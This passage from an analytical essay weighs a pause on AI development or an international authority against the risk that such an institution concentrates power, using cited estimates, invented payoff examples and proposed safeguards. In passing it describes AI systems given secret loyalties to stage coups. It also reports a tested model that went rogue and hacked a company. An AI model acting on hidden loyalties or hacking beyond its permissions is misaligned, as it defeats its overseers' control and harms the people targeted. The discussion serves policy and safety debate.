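| The work moves elsewhere | Development continues in secret or in less cooperative states. An exemption for national security moves it into the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of coups. |
| Danger builds up during the pause | Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends. The world also spends longer exposed to existing AI and other dangers that better AI might have reduced. |
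| The rules are empty | Companies fill in forms instead of reducing the real risks. |
| Rivalry gets worse | The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance. States cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A recession makes people see politics as a fight over limited resources. |
| Supporters lose influence | A pause comes too early and seems pointless, or people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows. Some campaigners turn to extremism. AI companies close ranks against safety researchers. |
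| The restraint outgrows its purpose | The system of enforcement pushes the world towards totalitarianism, or a short pause turns into a permanent ban. |

The campaign could cause several of these harms even if no pause followed. They are reasons to campaign carefully, but by the time governments are considering an agreement, much of that harm will already have happened, whatever they decide.

The remedies can also conflict. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but the leads he saw in early 2026 were only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international ban with good inspections might keep the work out of military projects, but it would be more likely to become permanent because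 development could not continue anywhere else. If enforcement were loose, the work would move to states that refused to join or cheated. Tighter enforcement therefore reduces the first danger in the table but increases the last.

Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these failures, and we can't judge how likely they are from how many he lists. Somebody could write an equally long list of ways continuing at full speed might go wrong. Bostrom also mentions that campaigning for a pause could have benefits even if the campaign fails, such as more money for safety research.

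A long list does help in estimating how many failures are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a second group, working independently, listed 12 ways for a pause to do harm, and 8 of them were among Bostrom's 14. The estimated total would be 14 × 12 ÷ 8 = 21. The two lists together contain 18, so about three would be missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones. The method also doesn't measure how serious the missing failures are.

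### Familiar institutions in unfamiliar conditions

Supporters of a new institution can reply that familiar institutions are also untested once conditions change enough. A contributor to Liberty Matters (2020) thinks large reforms are almost always much riskier than their supporters realize, but grants that our ignorance may also lead us to overrate the status quo and underrate its risks.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the familiar institutions have survived. *Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism IV.5 (2010)*, a blog essay, argues that an institution that has produced tolerable results in many different circumstances will probably cope with new ones. This is a good reason to keep it when mistakes would do great harm and nobody can tell which changes would be improvements. But an institution that has survived so far may still be leading to slow ruin. On the Scottish island of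 St Kilda, people dressed newborn babies' umbilical wounds with a mixture of seabird oil and dung. By the mid-nineteenth century, eight in ten children were dying of tetanus. The Norse settlers of Greenland kept their way of farming as the climate grew colder, and eventually starved.

Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades, through changes in government, technology and the number of nuclear states. That record is weak evidence of safety, but it at least concerns the danger in question. Corporate law is older but has never been tested with superintelligence, so the reply is much stronger for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons.

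It is also stronger when the present situation is already very bad. O'Hara compares Syria in 2016 with Luxembourg, and thinks a conservative might welcome radical change in Syria because there was much less left to ruin. In the invented example, carrying on already scores 0 if the hazard is real, so no unforeseen failure could make the new institution worse than that. But people who make this argument cannot just assume that the hazard is real, because that is usually the point in dispute.

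The reply is incomplete, because a new institution would be as untested in the changed conditions as the old ones, and it would also be new. Suppose changed conditions give every option a 10 percent chance of an unforeseen failure that scores 0, and being new gives the new institution an additional, independent chance of such a failure. With a 30 percent hazard, reform still wins if that additional chance is below about 3 percent, the same threshold as when the old institutions had no unforeseen failures.

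The result is different if the institution would slow the change in conditions. If this cut its own risk from changed conditions from 10 to 5 percent, it would still beat reform with up to an 8 percent chance of failing because it was new. A treaty that halts one dangerous line of research is more likely to bring this benefit than a world authority that changes how every state governs itself, because the treaty leaves most existing institutions closer to the conditions they have already survived.

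## Weigh the danger of concentrated power

Nobody can foresee every way a new institution might fail, but critics have described one failure in detail. Ambitious people might take the institution over, and outsiders might be too weak to remove them. The invented example gives this kind of capture a 20 percent chance and a score of 30 points. Both numbers are open to dispute, and so is the assumption that nobody could seize such power under business as usual.

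### How protection could turn into permanent rule

An institution meant to prevent a catastrophe that a single state or laboratory could cause has to find hidden work, overrule governments that refuse to cooperate, and keep working after its founders leave office. Rulers need the same abilities to stay in power. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls the question best-case thinking. The institution's powers may also grow gradually. In Caplan's example, a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

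**No outside rivals.** Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last very long. Caplan asks whether this was luck. He argues that failed policies did not bring them down, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions were starving. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. The Soviet Union and China changed course when new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth, which Caplan thinks happened mainly because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime can isolate itself, as communist Albania did, but then it falls behind and its neighbours may eventually overthrow it. The officials of a world government would have no other country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

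This explanation is plausible, but it relies on very few cases. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

Besides leaving people nowhere to move to, a world government might face weaker checks from voters. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that voters would know even less about its policies than about those of national governments.

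Caplan doubts that surveillance, which many people fear most, would make a totalitarian regime last longer, because rulers can keep a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the real threat to such a regime is secret sceptics within the ruling party, whom brain scans or genetic tests might expose. Drugs that extend life might also keep one dictator in power indefinitely. Caplan may underrate surveillance in a world state, where rulers would worry most that a region might break away and become the outside rival that the state otherwise lacks. The constant monitoring that Bostrom describes in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" would help them stop a breakaway early.

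**Control of a key resource.** Supporters of restraint often propose controlling the chips needed to develop advanced AI. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, which gives governments a good place to intervene. But controlling chips would also give whoever captured the system power over much of the economy.

AI chips are harder than uranium to control without widespread surveillance, although supporters of controls sometimes compare the two. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and it is hard to stop only the dangerous ones without looking at what everybody is computing. Some critics therefore accept export controls and checks on customers but think strict worldwide controls might add more risk than they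 remove, especially while many democracies are weakening. Carlsmith mentions technical proposals that might help, such as chips that report their location or connect only to approved machines. If these work well enough to replace searches of people's computing, the critics' objection would be much weaker.

**Automated enforcement.** *AI-enabled coups* (2025) studies how a small group could use AI to seize power. In their summary of it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak or delay. If AI systems that always obeyed orders replaced them, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

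Some critics doubt that a world authority would reduce the original danger. Present governments subsidize fossil fuels and inefficient farming within their own borders, even though no foreign rival prevents them from stopping. Having the power to solve a problem therefore does not guarantee that officials will use it. The critics add that a world government anxious to keep control would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. That is a reasonable warning about *n*, the chance that the original danger still causes a catastrophe. But a government without rivals would have less reason than today's states to race for new weapons.

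Totalitarian rulers may be worse at noticing a danger and sometimes better at dealing with one they take seriously. Caplan gives evidence for both. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people in totalitarian regimes are generally afraid to report bad news. But Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the economy's first priority.

### Caplan's estimates

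Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits his estimate involves guesswork, but prefers giving numbers to calling a risk "serious".

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
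| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Uniting the world raises the estimated risk from 0.1 to 25 percent, but founding a world government would raise it by less, because countries could also merge or conquer one another under business as usual. The overall estimate of 5 percent covers those possibilities, along with the deliberate founding of a world government, so the rise is probably between 20 and 25 percentage points.

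The estimates also conflict with Caplan's claim that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If the number of countries had even a 50 percent chance of falling to one, the overall risk would be at least 12.5 percent. An overall risk of 5 percent implies that this chance is at most about 20 percent. The estimates and the claim could both hold if Caplan means a looser union that leaves many countries formally independent.

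Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically but might not stay that way. Bostrom also suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent a country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. Much now depends on whether he was right about that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how whoever controlled superintelligence might use it to stop every rival AI programme by force.

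Caplan's 25 percent estimate applies to a world with only one country left, so we can't use it to judge the risk of a treaty that restricts one technology and leaves nearly 200 countries with their own armies. Such a treaty could increase the risk if it gradually led to political union, as Caplan thinks common environmental policies might, but most of the danger would come from the later steps toward union.

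### Enforcing a long pause

Matthew Barnett applied the tyranny objection to AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Any country that broke an agreement to pause might become immensely rich. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much less by being one, so he thinks a long pause would probably need a world government. Creating one might mean fighting countries that refused to join.

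Barnett's second argument is that falling costs would make a long pause hard to enforce. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he suggests that training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10²⁴ calculations, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. Computing prices have halved every two to three years, so if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, hardware progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms reduce the cost even faster, and a few people with modest equipment can find them. To stop them, officials would have to police research that most people regard as free speech. Barnett concludes that only a global police state could plausibly maintain a pause for more than a few decades, though he calls this uncertain. He also fears that the habits of such a state would persist after the pause ended, as the effects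 of communist rule on East German politics did after the Berlin Wall fell.

Carlsmith reaches a similar view of long pauses but is more hopeful about short ones. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. He expects that a large coalition could control chips well enough to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly researching algorithms, the coalition would need surveillance that he finds much scarier than controls on chips.

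The danger of tyranny depends heavily on how long the restraint lasts. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centres for a few years, but over several decades they would probably have to monitor researchers too. Suppose again that a technology carries a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, and that the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. If enforcement carried almost no risk of tyranny for ten years and 1 percent a year after that, then under the marginal rule the restraint would end after ten years instead of 29.

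Some opponents of a pause say both that it would fail and that it would lead to tyranny. These claims partly conflict, because a body too weak to stop a few secret laboratories is probably too weak to rule the world. An institution could still do both, oppressing ordinary people while failing to stop a powerful state from cheating. But anyone who raises both objections should divide the probability between them.

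### Why rival states may end up with one project

Many technologies have a regulator that doesn't own the products it approves. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs from competing companies. Carlsmith thinks a government could regulate AI in the same way. A company would submit evidence that its next system was safe, and neutral officials would review the evidence in confidence. If they approved the system, the company would go ahead and keep competing with the others. The officials could approve or reject an AI system, but they would not control it.

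No neutral party is available to judge whether rival states' systems are safe. If an international body had to approve an American system, its staff might need to study the developer's most valuable secrets. Some of the staff might be Chinese officials or secretly work for China, so the United States would expect the secrets to leak. A leak would also help any illegal project the inspectors had missed, which would shorten the time the restraint could last. China would have the same worry about its own systems.

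States could respond in several ways:

- They could share the secrets openly, but the leading country would lose its advantage, and its security services would probably object.
- They could stop all further development and approve nothing. This avoids the problem, but Carlsmith thinks such a ban would be hard to keep up for decades and would leave no clear way to end it.
- They could merge their work into one international project.
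- One country or coalition could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else, and approve only its own systems.

The last two put approval and ownership in the same hands, as Baruch's proposed authority for atomic energy would have done. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans in which one coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance. He cites a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which proposed that democracies seek military superiority through AI and offer its benefits to countries that cooperate.

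As a reason to fear a single owner, the economist Kaushik Basu notes in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that atomic bombs have been used in war only when one country had a monopoly. This is weak evidence, because the United States used them at the end of a world war and then kept its monopoly for another four years without using them again. It still counts against assuming that a single owner would be safe.

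States may be able to resist the pressure towards centralization that Carlsmith describes. AI tools might verify a system's safety without revealing how it works, or states might find evaluators whom both sides trust. Some kinds of restraint don't create this pressure. A company that drops out of the race gains no power over anyone, and a national regulator leaves several companies competing. But if only democracies show restraint, an authoritarian government could overtake them, which would also concentrate power.

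### Business as usual concentrates power too

Carrying on as usual may be no safer. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar (2025) notes that the world's three richest men are worth over $1 trillion and that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. Advanced AI could make power far more concentrated than it is today. Her summary, *New 80k problem profile*, explains that automation could reduce the value of human labour and give small groups large AI workforces, and that a company whose AI improved itself quickly might gain a huge lead over the others.

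Forethought's study of coups lists heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one. It describes three ways AI would help them, even in an established democracy. A leader could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems better than any human expert at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design.

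*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army might obey a foreign hacker, someone at the company that built it, or a president who wanted to stay in office. It also describes how one country's lead could widen without a coup. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts 10 percent richer stays 10 percent richer. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, starting at 10 percent a year for the poorer country. The richer country would then be 83 percent richer after eight years and eleven times as rich after nine. No real economy could follow that curve for long, but a short period of it might be enough to change who holds power.

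There is already some evidence of concentration. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant pointed to the share of the American stock market held by its ten largest companies and doubted that small reforms would correct it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in January 2026 that AI could empower authoritarians and lead to "a global totalitarian dictatorship" (The Irish Times, *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in September that even if companies learn to control superintelligence, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power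 in human history" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

A company with a large market share is still far from ruling permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that a convincing account must explain why the available ways to correct it would fail. Courts can break up companies, customers can switch, and other states can resist a country that tries to dominate them. Critics of a world authority can meet this standard more easily, because such an authority might remove the other states that could resist it. Critics of business as usual must explain how one group would first overcome all its rivals. The coup scenarios do explain this, but only if AI gives some group a very large lead.

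The reply is strongest when the proposed institution would restrain the technology that concentrates power. Carlsmith suggests that slowing AI could give societies time to adapt their checks and balances and stop one country from making a sudden bid for military supremacy. An institution that controlled only nuclear weapons would do nothing to prevent an AI-enabled coup. An institution that put all advanced AI into a single project might prevent a coup by a company but make it easier for the project's director to stage one. 80,000 Hours also warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient, which could happen in a national government as well as in a world authority.

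### The break-even condition

Both sides therefore have to compare two dangers under two arrangements. Let *E*₀ be the probability of extinction under business as usual and *T*₀ the probability of permanent tyranny, and let *E*₁ and *T*₁ be the same probabilities with the new institution. Count the loss from extinction as 1 and the loss from permanent tyranny as *w*, so that *w* = 1 means they are equally bad. Let *c* be the institution's other costs, such as lost freedom and delayed benefits, measured on the same scale. The expected losses are then:

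- business as usual: *E*₀ + *wT*₀
- new institution: *E*₁ + *wT*₁ + *c*

The institution is better than business as usual when:

*E*₀ − *E*₁ > *w*(*T*₁ − *T*₀) + *c*

An institution is worth creating if the fall in extinction risk exceeds *w* times the rise in tyranny risk, plus the other downsides. Suppose it lowers the risk of extinction by 6 percentage points and raises the risk of permanent tyranny by 4. With no other downsides, it is worth creating if *w* is below 6/4 = 1.5. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction should then support it, but someone who thinks it is twice as bad should not. If the other downsides are as bad as a 2-point rise in extinction risk, the break-even value of *w* falls to (6 − 2)/4 = 1.

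Only the increase in the risk of tyranny counts, so the risk under business as usual matters as much as the risk under the institution. In the table, the risk of permanent tyranny under the institution is 7 percent, and the institution again lowers the risk of extinction by 6 points.

| Tyranny risk under business as usual | Rise due to the institution | Break-even *w*, no other costs | Break-even *w*, other costs of 2 points |
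|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 points | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 3% | 4 points | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 2 points | 3 | 2 |
| 6% | 1 point | 6 | 4 |

If business as usual has a tyranny risk of 7 percent or more, the institution does not raise that risk. It then passes for any value of *w*, as long as its other harms total less than 6 points. Critics who count only the tyrannies an institution might cause are in effect using the first row.

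Caplan's estimates cover a thousand years, so they should be compared with the risk of extinction over the same period, not just this century. If Ord's risk of one in six per century continued for ten centuries, which is a strong assumption, the total risk would be 84 percent. A world government that halved the risk in each century would cut the total to 58 percent, a fall of 26 points. If it also raised the risk of tyranny by 20 to 25 points, the break-even *w* would be between about 1 and 1.3. Caplan's numbers are therefore a serious but not decisive objection to world government.

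The condition compares the institution only with business as usual, but reform, which is also in the payoff table, may be better than either. When the hazard has a 30 percent probability, reform is worth 74.6 points. The new institution is worth 88.5 points if it stays sound and 30 if somebody captures it. If the chance of capture is *k*, the institution's expected value is 88.5 − 58.5*k*, which is lower than reform's when *k* exceeds about 24 percent. The next table gives this limit for other hazards and other capture scores. Extinction scores 100 points less than a flourishing future, so the three capture scores correspond to a *w* of 0.7, 1 and 1.5.

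| Probability of the hazard | Capture scores 30 | Capture scores 0 | Capture scores −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 21% |

In the 30 percent row, the assumed 20 percent chance of capture is within the limit only if capture scores 30. Even then the margin is small. The limit is 24 percent, and it would fall to about 21 percent if a captured institution were also useless against the hazard because nobody dared to report bad news.

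Adding the risk of a power grab under business as usual has the opposite effect. Suppose some company or government has a 10 percent chance of seizing power under reform if there is no hazard, and that this outcome scores 30. Reform is then worth 69.8 points. If the new institution prevents such seizures, it remains the better choice with up to a 32 percent chance of capture. If it leaves the same 10 percent risk in place, the limit goes back to about 24 percent. Supporters who cite AI-enabled coups therefore need to show that their institution would prevent them.

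### How bad is permanent tyranny?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about *w*. Many people would put it below 1, because a tyranny leaves survivors who may have some good in their lives, and because a regime that looks permanent might still fall. Caplan notes that three-quarters of Cambodians survived three years of the Khmer Rouge, the totalitarian regime with the highest death rate per person. He also thinks future regimes might be less violent if drugs or genetic engineering made people docile. But he warns against using survival to minimize the harm, and suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

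The answer depends partly on whose interests count. Most people now alive would probably rather live under a harsh government than die, so someone who considers only them should choose a *w* below 1. If future generations count, a tyranny that lasted for thousands of years would affect far more people than are alive today, and whether it would be worse than extinction would depend on whether most of their lives were worth living.

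People may also be imagining different regimes. Suppose a permanent tyranny has a 60 percent chance of being fairly mild (*w* = 0.5), a 30 percent chance of being severe (*w* = 0.9), and a 10 percent chance of causing extreme suffering (*w* = 5). The average *w* is 1.07, but without the worst case it would be about 0.63. Two people who agree about ordinary dictatorships can therefore disagree about *w* because one of them takes a small chance of extreme cruelty more seriously.

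The break-even *w* also depends on whether the tyrannies would be permanent. If half of the 4-point rise consists of tyrannies that would end within a few decades, and their harm is small compared with extinction, the break-even *w* in the example doubles from 1.5 to 3. Those decades could still be terrible for the people who lived through them, so that harm belongs among the other disadvantages.

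Carlsmith criticizes people concerned about AI safety who leave tyranny out of the calculation. Some think that permanent authoritarianism could not be remotely as bad as extinction. Others think that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, so it hardly matters who tries. Carlsmith doubts that either reason is good enough to ignore the danger. The second reason implies that the probability *T*₀ is low because AI would defeat its owners too. But an institution that prevented superintelligence could still become a tyranny by older methods.

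Some of the best-known critics do not need a high *w* for their argument. Caplan accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. But he objects that people have often exaggerated their problems, and that movements demanding great sacrifices to avert a grave danger make totalitarianism more likely. Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state if it were clearly imminent. In 2023, he thought the arguments for such a catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real systems, and he cited GPT-4's good grasp of ordinary morality. By September 2026, CBS News had reported that a model tested by OpenAI had gone rogue and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This evidence from a real system doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent, but it weakens the claim that the danger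 is only theoretical.

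## Build in limits, review and an end date

The chance that somebody captures an institution depends partly on its design. In the invented example, with a 30 percent hazard and capture worth 30 points, cutting the chance of capture from 20 to 10 percent adds about 6 points to the new institution's expected value. But rules that make powers hard to abuse usually make them hard to use as well. If a safeguard made protection so slow or weak that the institution lost more than those 6 points, it would do more harm than good.

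### How much abuse to guard against

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls the view that constitutions should above all prevent the abuse of power "precautionary constitutionalism". He rejects this view, but in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* he first makes the best case for it. David Hume advised designers that "every man ought to be supposed a knave", which is roughly maximin applied to officials. Designers can follow this advice without believing that all officials are dishonest, because they may not know how many are, and one bad official may do more harm than a good one does good.

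Precautionary thinkers also fear that nobody will be able to undo an abuse. Plutarch describes a Roman law that let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without trial if they could prove the crime, because a tyrant who succeeded would be too powerful to try. These thinkers therefore want several overlapping safeguards that the officials bound by them cannot easily dismantle.

Vermeule prefers optimizing constitutionalism, which weighs abuse against the harm that a weak government does or allows. His chapter *Optimizing Constitutionalism* brings three main charges against safeguards, using categories from the economist Albert Hirschman:

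- **Futility.** A safeguard may fail just when people need it. When some Americans wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime, Alexander Hamilton replied that unrest had already forced Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to raise troops, and that written rules are a poor match for public necessity.
- **Jeopardy.** A safeguard against one danger may expose people to another. Hamilton argued that a country that could not prepare for war would invite invasion.
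- **Perversity.** A safeguard may bring about the abuse its designers feared. If checks and balances block every reform, people may welcome a dictator who sweeps them away. Vermeule cites evidence from Latin America, but notes that one scholar thinks unstable countries are simply more likely to choose presidential systems. He also cites research that suggests a roughly one-in-eight chance that term limits make coups more likely, since a leader who must leave office has less reason to obey the rules.

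Vermeule adds that courts can often deal with abuses case by case after they happen, so strict rules made in advance may be unnecessary.

*Optimal Abuse of Power* (2014) concludes that the best level of abuse is above zero. One of its three reasons is the cost of enforcement. Eliminating all abuse might take a large share of national income, and the inspectors and prosecutors who did it could abuse their own powers. Officials can watch one another in a circle, but this causes conflict and delay.

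The second reason is that a weak government cannot stop private abuse. The US Federal Trade Commission makes rules, charges companies with breaking them and then judges the cases. Cement producers accused of fixing prices complained that such a tribunal would be biased. In 1948 the Supreme Court rejected the complaint, partly because no other agency could have acted on the case and partly because the commissioners had gained expertise by investigating the industry.

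The third reason is that legislatures with many checks act too slowly to keep up with a fast-changing economy, so they delegate powers to officials and accept more abuse of those powers in return for speed.

All three reasons apply to an institution that guards against catastrophe. It too would need inspectors, and it would have to stop private laboratories as well as restrain its own staff. If it needed a year of consultation before each inspection, it would be of little use against a pathogen that somebody could make in a month.

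In *A Fox in the Hedges*, Turley (2015) objects that Vermeule never clearly defines the risks he wants to balance or explains how much weight each should get. People who see the growth of executive power as an existential threat to democracy will not think Vermeule's approach optimal. Turley recalls a fable in which a fox boasts of its many tricks for escaping hunters, while a cat knows only how to climb a tree. When the dogs arrive, the cat climbs a tree, but the fox dies because it cannot decide which trick to use.

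The political theorist Jon Elster doubted that anyone could say, for example, whether constitutional judges should serve for six years or eight. Vermeule's partial answer to the problem of weights is that designers can still make small changes whose benefits clearly outweigh their drawbacks, and stop when they can no longer tell. He admits that this may leave them with an arrangement that only a large change could improve.

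### When one abuse could be permanent

Small changes work well when people can survive their mistakes. Suppose a government commits 50 serious abuses in a century. If courts and voters can undo all of them, people may tolerate the abuses for the sake of an effective government. But if each abuse has a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. If that happened, nobody could make the next small change, and there might be no independent court left to provide a remedy.

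Vermeule's best reply is that safeguards can also cause extreme harm. A rule that stopped an institution from acting in time could lead to extinction, so the possibility of permanent loss strengthens the jeopardy argument against safeguards as well as the case for precaution. In the invented example, cutting the chance of capture from 20 to 10 percent raises the expected score by about 6 points if capture scores 30, 9 points if it scores 0, and 14 points if it scores −50. The risk of permanent tyranny therefore justifies giving up more points for a safeguard, but still not 20.

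Vermeule is therefore right that both dangers should be weighed, but his tolerance of abuse should not extend to every kind. If officials pad their budgets or inspect some members unfairly, others can correct this later, so ordinary balancing is enough. It is much more dangerous if they cancel a renewal vote, take over the bodies that oversee them or secretly build the technology they are supposed to restrain. Strict safeguards against these abuses are worth having even if they slow the institution down, because they protect people's ability to correct the institution's other failures.

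### Eight safeguards

| Safeguard | Failure it guards against | Main cost | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Officials extend their powers into new fields | They cannot respond when the danger changes form | They keep describing new activities as necessary for the old task |
| Separate approvers and builders | Developers approve their own unsafe work | Approvers know less, and decisions take longer | Approvers almost never refuse, or their leaders routinely overrule them |
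| Several overseeing bodies | One group captures the only overseer | Deadlock | The overseers never disagree, or one government chooses them all |
| Transparency | Abuse stays hidden | Dangerous knowledge may leak | The public learns of failures only from leaks |
| Pilot | Members discover a flaw after everyone has joined | Delay | Nobody said beforehand what would count as failure |
| Staged powers tied to evidence | Officials get powers before anyone has shown a need | The danger may arrive between stages | Powers increase but never decrease |
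| Sunset clause with renewal by supermajority | Powers outlast the danger | A minority can end an institution that people still need | Renewals pass without debate |
| Right of exit | Members cannot escape a captured institution | Members leave to do forbidden work | Nobody could afford to leave, or members win exemptions by threatening to |

A narrow mandate is hardest to keep when the danger is new. In a 1947 case that Vermeule discusses, the Supreme Court let a financial regulator decide a matter for which it had no general rule, because agencies cannot foresee every problem. A protective institution could have a similar power for a few months, then need its members' consent to keep using it.

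American law also offers a way to partly separate functions within one agency. In formal cases at the Federal Trade Commission, a judge who is independent of the prosecuting staff decides first, and the commissioners may then overrule the decision. A body that both developed and licensed a dangerous technology could likewise have independent reviewers decide first, and require its leaders to publish their reasons whenever they overruled a refusal.

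Adding overseers does not always increase deadlock. Suppose each overseer has a 20 percent chance of being captured and, if not captured, a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a necessary action, and that these chances are independent.

| Approval rule | Chance that captors control enough overseers | Chance that sound overseers block a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 20% | 10% |
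| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three overseers to agree protects better against capture than relying on one overseer, and is less likely to block emergency action. Requiring all three to agree gives much more protection against capture but would often block emergency action, so it makes more sense for rare decisions such as extending the institution's powers. This protection depends heavily on the overseers being independent of each other. If somebody has a 5 percent chance of capturing all three at once, no voting rule can bring the risk of capture below 5 percent.

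Transparency is especially difficult for projects that handle dangerous knowledge. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An institution could keep weapon designs secret but publish its budget, its rules and the number of inspections it carried out. Officials who want to hide an abuse will still call it a security matter, so outsiders with clearance need to check the secret material.

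A pilot is useful only if it teaches people something they can use later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the model leaves out competition, so it is of little use for analysing rival states, but the same test works for institutions. In the invented example, if a pilot would reveal every design that somebody would later capture, governments could choose reform in those cases. On average, they would do 8.9 points better than if they founded the institution now. If the pilot revealed only half of those designs, the gain would be 4.5 points. Either gain has to outweigh the pilot's drawbacks, including the risk of catastrophe while it runs.

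A pilot among willing states may reveal little about cheating or capture. The first states to join are probably those least likely to cheat, and few people would bother to take over a body with hardly any power. The pilot's organizers should therefore test the weak points, for example by hiding a mock laboratory from the inspectors or asking staff to carry out an illegal order.

### Sunset clauses and emergency powers

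A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. An early example is in the US Constitution, which bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. *Optimizing Constitutionalism* notes that a standing army became a regular feature of the federal government only after the Civil War. Congress has kept funding one, so the clause did not keep the army small, but the army still depends on elected representatives for its money.

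More recent American examples are mixed. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an end date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several renewals, when the House and Senate could not agree. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. That end date is a weak check because the person who holds the powers decides whether to keep them. A sunset clause should leave renewal to people who do not hold the powers, and the powers should lapse if those people do nothing.

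The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule for presidential emergency powers, a "supermajoritarian escalator" under which each renewal needs a larger majority in Congress than the last. Vermeule objects that legislators may grant powers more freely if they know that renewal will be harder. This is plausible, but he does not measure how strong the effect is.

Shorter grants could still reduce the total time under emergency powers. Suppose that without the rule, legislators grant powers in 20 percent of crises and the powers last ten years, an average of two years per crisis. If the rule led them to grant powers in every crisis, but for only six months each time, the average would fall to six months. For ordinary abuses, this would be a large improvement. But if a would-be dictator needs only a few weeks of emergency powers to take over permanently, the number of grants matters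 more than their length, and the rule would make grants five times as frequent. The rule should therefore make the first grant difficult too, at least for powers over elections, overseers and armed forces.

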